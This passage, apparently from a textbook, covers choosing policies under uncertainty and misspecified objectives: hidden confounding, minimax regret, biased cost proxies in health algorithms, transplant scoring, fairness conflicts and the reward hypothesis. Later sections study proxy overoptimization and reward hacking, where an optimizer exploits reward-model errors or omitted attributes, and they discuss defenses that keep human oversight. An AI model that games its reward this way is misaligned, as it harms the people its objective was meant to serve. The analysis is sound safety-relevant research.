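A hospital with detailed records can choose treatments according to age, symptoms and other characteristics, but an algorithm that assumes there is no hidden confounding may learn a harmful policy from those records. Observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. A randomized trial then found more heart disease among the women who took it, and researchers stopped that part of the trial early.

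Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use this case to motivate a method that prepares for the worst hidden confounding within a chosen limit, Λ. This is the same limit on the odds of treatment as in the kidney-stone example. The method compares each candidate policy with a baseline, such as current care:

1. Estimate each patient's chance of getting the treatment they actually got, and weight the patient by one divided by that chance. A patient with a one-in-three chance gets a weight of 3.
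2. Let each weight w vary between 1 + (w − 1)/Λ and 1 + Λ(w − 1). If Λ is 2, a weight of 3 can become anything from 2 to 5.
3. Find the weights in these ranges that make the candidate look worst compared with the baseline. This is quick, because the algorithm can sort patients by how much they count against the candidate, then give the smallest weights to those below a cutoff and the largest to those above it.
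4. Adjust the policy to do better under those weights, and repeat.

The baseline can never do worse than itself, so the algorithm can choose it when no other policy is better in the worst case. Kallus and Zhou prove that the learned policy does no worse than the baseline on average, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the number of records grows. The guarantee requires bounded outcomes, a reasonable chance of each treatment for every kind of patient, a limit on how complex the policy can be, and a large enough Λ. Their measure, which they call regret, compares a policy with the baseline rather than with the best available choice, so the method is closer to keeping the present practice than to minimax regret.

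Jin and colleagues argue that this method is too cautious because its bound on the improvement is looser than necessary. They instead use the tightest bounds that the data and Λ allow, building on Dorn and Guo's work. Their estimates are also "doubly robust", meaning here that small errors in the estimated treatment chances and outcomes have little effect on a policy's estimated value. Standard software can then search for the best policy.

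The proposed maximin rule has two versions. Max-min improvement treats a group only if the lowest possible effect is positive. Max-min welfare treats a group if its worst possible outcome with treatment is better than its worst possible outcome without it, as in the second maximin example.

In simulations with 2,000 records, a method that assumed no hidden confounding treated 95% of people. Max-min improvement gave the best average outcome when Λ was set to about 2.7, although the true value was about 4.5. The simulated confounder probably did less damage than the worst one that a Λ of 4.5 allows, so guarding against that worst case led to a worse average outcome than using the lower Λ.

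### Who should get job training?

Jin and colleagues tested both versions on the earlier example of a job-training program for disadvantaged American adults. Officials had randomly made 6,133 of 9,223 applicants eligible. Of the eligible applicants, 4,015 took part, as did 43 ineligible people. Participation therefore depended partly on the applicants' choices, which may reflect motivation or childcare duties that the data don't record.

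The outcome was earnings over 30 months, minus $1,216 per participant for the program's cost. A policy could set one threshold for years of education and another for previous earnings.

With Λ = 1, max-min welfare and max-min improvement both selected for training people with more than 7.5 years of education and previous earnings below $40,800, which was almost everyone. Max-min improvement selected almost nobody once Λ reached 1.5. Max-min welfare still selected people with at least 10.5 years of education and earnings below $35,144 at Λ = 2, but only about 5% of applicants at Λ = 2.5 and above.

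The paper used the bounds from random eligibility as a benchmark for Λ. Being at least as cautious as those bounds for 80% of applicants required a Λ of 2.5 for max-min improvement and 4.5 for max-min welfare. At those values, both versions train few people or none, so the more selective policy at Λ = 2 assumes less hidden confounding than the benchmark suggests.

A minimax-regret policy based on the eligibility bounds would train about 96% of applicants. Jin and colleagues object that this is too broad to help with targeting, but it could still be the right policy if training helps most people. Their application shows that the choice of rule can matter as much as the data. It can't show which rule works best, because they report whom each policy would train but not what those people would earn.

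### When the bounds are estimates

Bounds estimated from a finite sample can be wrong. Statistical treatment choice deals with this by evaluating the procedure for turning data into a decision. The procedure's expected regret is its average regret over all the samples it might have received.

Montiel Olea and colleagues give the example of a government considering a policy already tested in other countries. Suppose one trial abroad found an improvement of 10 points with a standard error of 4, and the government assumes that the effect at home differs by at most 20 points. The estimated bounds are then −10 and +30, the same as for the hospital.

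A common first step is to discard any procedure if another is at least as good whatever the truth is and better in some cases. When the data identify the effect and the estimate has normally distributed error, this step leaves only procedures that adopt the policy once the estimate passes some threshold. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when the data only bound the effect (partial identification) and errors are normal, the step discards nothing. Even a procedure that adopts the policy only if the estimate is between 3 and 4 points would survive.

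Minimax regret is more selective, but it may not give a single answer. Let k be the largest difference the government allows between the two countries, and let σ be the standard error. With one trial, there are two cases:

- If k is less than about 1.25σ, the only minimax-regret procedure is to adopt the policy for everyone when the estimate is positive.
- If k is more than about 1.25σ, infinitely many procedures have the same worst expected regret, and simple thresholds are not among them.

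A more precise trial can therefore lead the government to randomize. If the standard error were 20 points instead of 4, the government would not randomize, because the noise in the estimate would already make its decision partly random.

The example falls into the second case, since 20 is more than 1.25 × 4. One solution comes from work by Stoye in 2012, which Yata later extended. Its share of people who get the policy follows a normal curve. Montiel Olea and colleagues propose another, in which the share rises in a straight line until everyone gets the policy. Applying their formulas to the example gives these shares:

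| Estimate abroad (points) | Estimated bounds at home | Straight-line share | Normal-curve share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 to 30 | 75% | 74% |
| 20 | 0 to 40 | 100% | 90% |
| 25 | 5 to 45 | 100% | 95% |

Both procedures have a worst expected regret of 10 points, which occurs when the true effect abroad is zero. But if that effect is 25 points, the worst expected regret is about 0.2 points for the straight line and 2.6 for the normal curve. The straight line also randomizes less often, and only when the estimated bounds include both positive and negative effects. It seems the better choice here, but the government needs a reason other than minimax regret to prefer it.

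Finding an exact minimax solution can also be very hard. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for finding a nearly optimal mixture of procedures from a fixed list. The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the state of the world in which the current mixture does worst. It then reduces the weights of the procedures that do badly in that state and repeats. With 100 procedures whose expected regrets lie between 0 and 1, it needs at most 3,685 rounds to get within 0.05 of the lowest worst-case expected regret that any mixture of them can achieve. Each round can still be slow, because the algorithm has to find the worst state again.

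Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, found at least one policy recommendation in 321 of 471 empirical economics papers. He warns that a minimax-regret guarantee applies to the average over possible samples, so a policymaker can't tell from it how good the advice from one particular sample is. The worst case behind the guarantee may also be implausible, or the data may already have ruled it out.

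Opocher suggests considering only the worst cases that remain possible after seeing the data, which would combine minimax and Bayesian ideas. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) studies a related approach that uses a set of priors instead of one. The best plan made before seeing the data generally differs from the best choice made afterwards, and either may involve randomizing. A designer using this approach must therefore decide whether the algorithm should stick to its original plan once the data arrive.

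## What happens when the stated objective leaves something out?

Every rule for choosing under uncertainty needs an objective, and designers can get it wrong. Sometimes the problem is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, such as spending on a patient in place of how ill the patient is. Other times the objective measures something that matters but omits the rest, such as when it counts the stones a treatment clears but not the complications it causes.

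### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals rely on commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used. Unusually for outside researchers, the team had access to the algorithm's inputs and predictions, the outcome it was trained to predict, and data on the patients' later health.

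The data came from primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm used one year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

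The scores were about right as predictions of cost for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same scores.

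This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work, child care and lower trust in the health system. They also cite a trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will reproduce this gap.

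To measure the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the program's threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No retrained algorithm came close to that share.

A model's label is the quantity it learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label, and tested them on patients not used in training. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

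| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of these labels. Yet the Black share of the top group almost doubled between the first and the last. The usual checks would not have revealed the problem, because the industry judged these tools by how well they predicted cost, as a Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms did.

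Doctors corrected little of it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each score band.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the model's label with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

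A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy. Records list only diagnosed illnesses, and the Black patients in this study had fewer outpatient visits, so the count may understate how ill they were. It also measures need, which can differ from how much a patient would benefit from the program.

### Payoffs that the comparison leaves out

Changing the label helps when the objective measures the wrong thing, but an objective can also be perfectly measured and still cover only part of what the decision-maker cares about. American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant before trial. Suppose an algorithm predicts who will miss a court date, and its developers show that it would have prevented more missed dates than the judges did while jailing the same number of people. The judges may also have been trying to prevent violent crime or avoid racial inequities. The algorithm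 then seems better than the judges because the comparison leaves out some of the payoffs they were weighing. Economists call this error omitted payoff bias.

An invented case shows how this works. A judge can jail only one of two defendants:

| | Chance of missing court | Chance of a violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant A | 30% | 1% |
| Defendant B | 20% | 5% |

If released, defendant A has a 30% chance of missing court and a 1% chance of committing a violent crime, while defendant B has a 20% chance of missing court and a 5% chance of committing a violent crime. An algorithm that considers only missed court dates would jail A. If a violent crime counts w times as much as a missed court date, the expected harm is 0.30 + 0.01w from releasing A and 0.20 + 0.05w from releasing B. Releasing B is worse when w is above 2.5, so a judge who considers violence ten times as bad as a missed court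 date should jail B. A comparison based on court dates alone would count that decision as a mistake.

Reporting the algorithm's results separately for each outcome partly solves this problem. If the algorithm does better than the judges on missed court dates, violent crime and racial disparities, the weight given to each hardly matters. But nobody can do this for outcomes that aren't in the records, such as harm to a defendant's children. Bail records also show what defendants did only if a judge released them.

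### Five years of survival

The score that ranks British patients for liver transplants does better than a prediction of risk, because it estimates benefit directly. Since March 2018, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), the ranking has mainly covered adults and larger children, and livers from donors who died of brain death. The Transplant Benefit Score is

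expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Years of life beyond the fifth count for nothing.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without one and 10 with one. The younger patient would gain 32 years and the older one 9. The five-year limit reduces these gains to 2 and 4 years, so the liver goes to the older patient.

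Records from 1,808 patients at the Scottish transplant unit, combined with synthetic data, suggest that the score favors older people. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although standard measures of disease severity were the same. Predicted survival after a transplant hardly differed, at 1,599 and 1,573 days, both near the limit of about 1,826. Nearly all of the gap in scores came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.

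The incomplete objective is only part of the explanation, because the waiting-list predictions may also be wrong. A longer time limit would bring the objective closer to what patients care about, but it would also make those predictions harder to get right. Few patients are still waiting after two years, so NHS Blood and Transplant had to estimate part of the survival curve from other registries and clinical judgment.

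*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplantation did not worsen, as the scheme intended. Two years of results can't show how many later years of life the new priorities gained or lost, and people may reasonably disagree about how much those years should count.

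### Optimizing part of what matters

A hospital that ranks patients by cost makes poor choices, but it doesn't push cost as high as it can go. More harm is possible when a system keeps changing the world to raise an incomplete objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when the harm has no limit. Their model has four parts:

- The world has L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility U rises with each of them.
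- All attributes draw on a shared resource. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- An optimizer receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others. It moves through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can go, or grows without limit.

The paper first shows that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimizer could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy score.

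Suppose an optimizer divides 10 units of a resource among three attributes, a, b and c. True utility is ln a + ln b + ln c, and the proxy is ln a + ln b. Attribute c starts with 6 units, and the optimizer always divides the rest equally between a and b.

| Units left for c | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.39 | 3.18 |
| 3.33 | 2.41 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 0.1 | 3.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 3.22 | −1.39 |
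| 0.0001 | 3.22 | −5.99 |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together, because c has more than an equal share. True utility peaks at the equal split and then falls without limit as c approaches zero, while the proxy keeps rising. As c falls from 0.1 to 0.01 units, the proxy rises by 0.02 and true utility drops by 2.3.

This is why stronger optimization can do more harm. A weak optimizer that can't find further improvements when c is at 3 has done some good. A stronger one with the same objective continues, and each further unit it takes from c does more harm than the one before. When c is at 0.01, moving resources away from it raises the proxy at a rate of 0.2 per unit and lowers the logarithm of c at a rate of 100 per unit.

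The result depends on the shape of the utility function. If true utility were simply a + b + c, it would stay at 10 throughout. With square roots in place of logarithms, it would fall from 5.48 at the equal split to 4.47 and stop there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact condition for a fall below any level. For every utility level u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

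must be compact, which means closed and bounded. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. If this holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level u, full optimization eventually takes utility below u, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If it doesn't hold, some incomplete proxy exists that an optimizer can maximize while utility keeps returning to a certain level or above.

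The proof of the first half is short. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimizer can still lower an omitted attribute and raise a counted one, which gives a higher proxy score than any state in the set. A full optimizer therefore ends up outside the set, where utility is below u. (Their utility function covers all real numbers and their floors can lie far below zero. In the example with 10 units the floor is zero, and the logarithm makes the fall unlimited.)

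A sufficient condition is easier to check. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. The theorem applies if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resource, and each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as that attribute grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but they include only the first two in the proxy. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the optimizer raises both to about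 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. The loss is limited because the squares of negative values also count toward the limit, so pushing the omitted attributes below zero would leave less room for the other two.

The theorem describes a model and doesn't show how often real systems meet its conditions. Many never optimize as hard as the theorem requires. It also assumes that the counted attributes compete with the omitted ones and have no other link to them.

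### Learned rewards

Developers of language models often can't write down what makes an answer good. Instead, they ask people to compare answers, train a reward model to predict the comparisons, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and because it is learned, it has errors that nobody chose. Some of the highest scores may be errors, so training the language model to seek high scores can favor answers that the reward model overrates.

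A rare scoring error can determine which answer a system keeps, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system draws n answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The true quality of ordinary answers is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the reward model scores them perfectly. But one answer in 1,000 is worthless and contains a trick that earns it a score of 12.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the winner is worthless | Average score | Average true quality |
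|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 3% | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 12.0 | 0.1 |

The reward model scores 99.9% of the answers correctly and would probably do extremely well on an ordinary accuracy test, but true quality still collapses under strong selection. This mechanism differs from the one in the theorem because it involves no shared resource, though in both cases the proxy keeps rising after the real objective starts to fall. The outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. If the reward model never scored a worthless answer above 9, drawing more answers would keep helping.

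### Stopping early, staying close and updating

The simplest defense is to stop optimizing early. In the example the best stopping point is about 30 answers, and for the three attributes it is the equal split. The proxy scores don't show where that point is, so someone has to measure true quality, at least on a sample. If the people checking the answers overrate the same ones as the reward model, they will stop too late. Stopping early also can't help when the starting point is already the best one, because any optimization of the proxy does harm.

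Another defense is to keep the system near behavior that people already know to be acceptable. When training a language model, developers can subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

average reward − λ · (divergence from the original model)

The divergence is usually the Kullback–Leibler measure from the air-conditioner example, and λ sets how much it counts. A large λ prevents most of the harm but also most of the improvement. A small divergence can still allow harm. Picking the best of 30 answers raises true quality from 5.0 to 9.4, with a divergence of about 2.4. A model that used the worthless trick in 10% of its answers and otherwise behaved as before would have a divergence of only 0.37, but its average quality would fall to 4.5.

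Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze a stricter version in which the optimizer must leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. If the proxy is true utility with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Suppose the 10 units start out with 1 in a, 3 in b and 6 in c. With c held at 6, the optimizer evens out a and b at 2 each, and true utility rises from 2.89 to 3.18. It can't reach the maximum of 3.61, because that would require taking units from c. The larger difficulty in practice is that the designer has to protect attributes nobody has listed.

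The third defense is to update the objective as the world changes. In the model, a person checks the state at regular intervals and can issue a new proxy or switch the optimizer off. Without further assumptions, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once, because before the next check it might destroy a large amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimizer, which takes from omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the counted ones. They prove that if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. With 2, 2 and 6 units, the sensitivities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/6, so a proxy based on a and b is the right one until the three amounts are nearly equal, when the person has to change the proxy or stop optimizing.

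The person can also update the proxy while protecting the attributes it omits. If each new proxy covers the most and the least sensitive attributes and the others stay fixed, the process converges to the best possible state, given diminishing returns and a suitably shaped resource limit. From the same starting point of 1, 3 and 6 units, the first step evens out a and c at 3.5 each and raises true utility to 3.60, almost the maximum. This method requires the person to know the sensitivities, react faster than the optimizer does damage, and keep the power to change its objective.

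The cost-prediction case is one example of updating an objective. The repair needed only a new label, but it came after the algorithm was in wide use and researchers had compared its scores with health data that the cost target ignored. Other approaches keep several objectives separate or treat the true objective as unknown and try to learn it.

### When a proxy is good enough

Designers can't avoid proxies, but a proxy can be adequate if it stays causally tied to the goal. Any action the optimizer can take that raises the proxy must also advance the goal, or at least not set it back. A correlation in past records doesn't guarantee this. Better teaching raises both exam results and knowledge, so exam results are a reasonable objective for a school that can only improve its lessons. If the school can also obtain the questions in advance, the same objective fails. A more capable optimizer has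 more actions to choose from, so a proxy that works for a weak system may not work for a strong one.

The tie can also come from the omitted attribute itself. Return to the 10 units, and suppose a is effort spent on selling advertisements, while c is community well-being. If users leave when well-being is low, revenue might depend on both, say as a × c. A proxy that counts revenue and b is then

ln(a × c) + ln b = ln a + ln b + ln c

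which is exactly true utility. The designer never measured well-being, but the optimizer has to protect it in order to earn revenue. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the proxy now depends on every attribute.

A weak tie helps less. If revenue is a × c^0.1, the optimizer gives about 4.76 units each to a and b and 0.48 to c. True utility ends at 2.38, which is far better than an unlimited fall but worse than the 3.18 at the starting point of 2, 2 and 6. The strength of the tie is a causal effect, so records alone may not reveal it. A company could estimate it by improving well-being for some randomly chosen communities and measuring the effect on revenue, as long as the experiment runs long enough for unhappy users to leave.

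## Can conflicting objectives be reduced to a single number?

Designers can measure every objective correctly and still find that no option is best on all of them. Someone then has to decide how much of one objective to give up for another. A common proposal is to combine the objectives into a single number and maximize it. Researchers have proved under what conditions such a number exists, but they disagree about whether anyone can work it out in advance and whose preferences it should represent.

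### Two standards of fairness that conflict

COMPAS is a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica analyzed its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of high-risk defendants reoffended in each. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why they went together. Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

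- The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend but have a high-risk rating.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk rating.

Simple counting links them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

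If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must also differ. In the county's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose a program has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30% for both groups. The table shows the results for 1,000 defendants from each group.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
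| Reoffend and have a high-risk rating | 357 | 273 |
| Don't reoffend but have a high-risk rating | 238 | 182 |
| False positive rate | 238/490 = 49% | 182/610 = 30% |

A designer who closes this gap creates another. If the program gives fewer Black defendants a high-risk rating and keeps the PPV at 60%, their false positive rate can fall to 30%, but the program then misses 57% of Black reoffenders, compared with 30% of white ones. If both error rates are 30% in both groups, a high-risk rating means a 71% chance of reoffending for a Black defendant and a 60% chance for a white one. All the measures can match only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the program makes no mistakes.

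*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by a co-author of a similar theorem about probability scores, notes that such results apply to human judges as well as to programs. It finds no consensus on which standard to give up. Some researchers prefer ratings that mean the same in every group, because a judge needs accurate information. Others prefer equal error rates, because a defendant who would not have reoffended is harmed by a false alarm. Still others would use the ratings to offer support instead of punishment, so that the gaps that remain do less harm.

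A court could still rank the possible programs with one number by giving each kind of mistake a weight. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At 2.6, the mistakes of the program in the table are equivalent to about 640 false alarms per 1,000 Black defendants. The total for the version that misses 57% of Black reoffenders is about 900, so the court would choose the program in the table. But this total ignores the gap between the groups, so a court that cares about the gap would have to add a penalty for it. The formula shows that the court can't avoid a trade-off, but it doesn't show whether a number can express the trade-off the court wants.

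### The case for one number

The strongest general argument for a single number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns a person who compares gambles, meaning outcomes with known probabilities. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out its four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
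- **Transitivity:** a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when the person has the same chance of getting C instead in both cases.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The theorem shows that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if, for some utility function, the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

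Continuity also gives a way to find the utilities. Suppose a patient with a kidney stone cares about both clearing the stone and avoiding complications. The best outcome, a cleared stone without complications, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, a remaining stone with complications, gets 0. If the patient is indifferent between a cleared stone with complications and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the cleared stone with complications has a utility of 0.7. The patient has combined two objectives in one number without choosing a weight for either.

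Reinforcement learning applies this idea to machines. An agent acts, receives a number called a reward after each step, and learns by trial and error to increase the total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of some reward.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, claim instead that maximizing a reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. For example, a squirrel that minimizes hunger has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. In their view, even a reward for collecting round pebbles could lead an agent to learn about tides, persuade people to help and build a company. They also state that a scalar reward, a single number, can represent weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk. They regard methods that handle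 several objectives as specialized, and doubt that solutions to specialized problems usually generalize.

These claims need different evidence. The program AlphaZero learned to play Go at a very high level from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. This supports the claim that a simple reward can produce complex abilities, but it doesn't test whether conflicting objectives can be combined, because winning was already a single objective. The agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might also become highly capable while ignoring everything people care about.

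### Are several rewards better than one?

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that maximizing one number could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. But they argue that intelligence in general involves conflicting objectives, and that agents should receive a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective.

A weighted sum of the objectives can never select certain Pareto-optimal options, whatever the weights. This is a limit of weighted sums, and there are other ways to combine objectives into a single number.

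A single number generally cannot represent a lexicographic preference, in which one objective has absolute priority and another only breaks ties. Suppose a car should put safety first and consider speed only between equally safe routes. However heavily a weighted sum counts safety, a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a small enough loss of safety. A lexicographic preference rules out such trade-offs and so violates continuity. However, a passenger who really held this preference would never accept the slightest extra risk to save an hour. If there are only a few possible outcomes and no gambles between them, a large enough weight on safety gives the right order.

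Their most practical argument is that an agent that has learned only from a combined total may have to start again when the weights change, because it has no record of how its actions affected each objective. An agent that learns about the objectives separately can adapt almost at once. Even if a single number exists at any given moment, this is a good reason to keep the objectives separate during learning, using the methods in the next section.

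The evidence from biology is weaker. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single signal could not combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days. But a number that depends on the animal's current state could give pain more weight in an emergency. Vamplew and colleagues show that animals have separate drives, but a single number could still describe how an animal trades them off.

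They also consider scalar rewards undesirable for powerful systems because of the risk of unsafe or unethical behavior. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports this worry, since leaving attributes out of the reward leads to harm in it. But a vector reward that omits an attribute has the same problem.

### The utility of an average and the average utility

Suppose a clinic can choose one of three programs for two patients. The programs give the patients (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4) extra years of healthy life. All three are Pareto-optimal. If the first patient's years have weight w and the second's have weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are

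10w, 10(1 − w) and 4

At least one of the first two programs always scores 5 or more, so (4, 4) never wins, whatever the weights. If the third program gave both patients 6 years, it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

Other formulas that produce a single number do select (4, 4). If the clinic scores each program by the patient who does worse, the scores are 0, 0 and 4. If it adds the square roots of the two patients' results, the scores are about 3.2, 3.2 and 4.

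Suppose the clinic can also toss a coin to choose between the first two programs. Each patient then gets 5 years on average, which is better than 4 years each. But whichever way the coin lands, one patient gets nothing.

| Option | Average for each patient | Worse of the two averages | Average of the worse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Second program | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
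| Third program | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss is best in the third column and joint worst in the fourth. If U is the rule for combining the two patients' results x and y, and E is the average over chance, the columns show

utility of the average = U(E[x], E[y])

average utility = E[U(x, y)]

The two measures are equal for a weighted sum. For other rules they can differ, and designers have to decide which one they mean. With square roots, the coin toss scores about 4.5 on the first measure and 3.2 on the second, while the third program scores 4 on both.

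The utility of the average makes sense when a choice recurs and the results add up. If the numbers were weekly hours of home nursing, a clinic could alternate between the patients, and over a year each would receive the average, about 5 hours a week. When the choice is made once and can't be reversed, the average of the utilities better reflects how the patients end up. But someone might still prefer the coin toss because it gives both patients a fair chance.

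Only rules that rank options by average utility always satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A clinic that scores each option by the lower of the two patients' averages gives each of the first two programs a 0 but a toss between them a 5. This violates independence, which implies that a toss between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. A clinic that scores each final outcome by its worse-off patient and then averages these scores satisfies all four axioms. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer weighted sums of the objectives, and a clinic can choose (4, 4) without violating the axioms.

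### When can a reward express a preference?

Bowling and colleagues work out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. If the preferences meet the four axioms, every history has a utility. One can then define the reward for each step as how much that step raises the utility of the history so far.

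That reward may depend on everything that has happened. Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences must meet a fifth axiom. Let t be a first step, and let A and B be two ways of continuing. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step t. Taking the step first may shrink the difference between the two continuations, but it may not reverse or enlarge it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that

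u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average u.

The nursing example violates the fifth axiom. Suppose the clinic gives 10 hours to one of two patients each week for two weeks, and judges the result by the lower of the patients' totals. After a first week with the first patient, a week with the second raises the lower total to 10, while another week with the first leaves it at 0. But without that first week, the two choices are equally good, since one patient gets nothing either way. The left side of the equation is 10 and the right side is 0, so no Markov reward fits this objective.

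The clinic can fix this by giving the agent each patient's total so far. Each week's reward is then the rise in the lower total, which depends only on the information the agent currently has. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same kind of fix for an agent designed to reduce the variance of its results.

More memory doesn't help when preferences violate independence, as they often do under rules about averages. Suppose a hospital wants to clear as many stones as possible with complications in at most 20% of patients. On the partly invented figures used earlier, keyhole surgery clears 78% of stones and causes complications in 15% of patients, while open surgery clears 83% and causes complications in 30%. The hospital must choose keyhole surgery. Now suppose half the patients have no operation, and 10% of their stones clear anyway, without complications. Open surgery for the other half brings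 the overall complication rate to 15% and the share of stones cleared to 46.5%, compared with 44% for keyhole surgery. The hospital now prefers open surgery, although the same change was made to both options.

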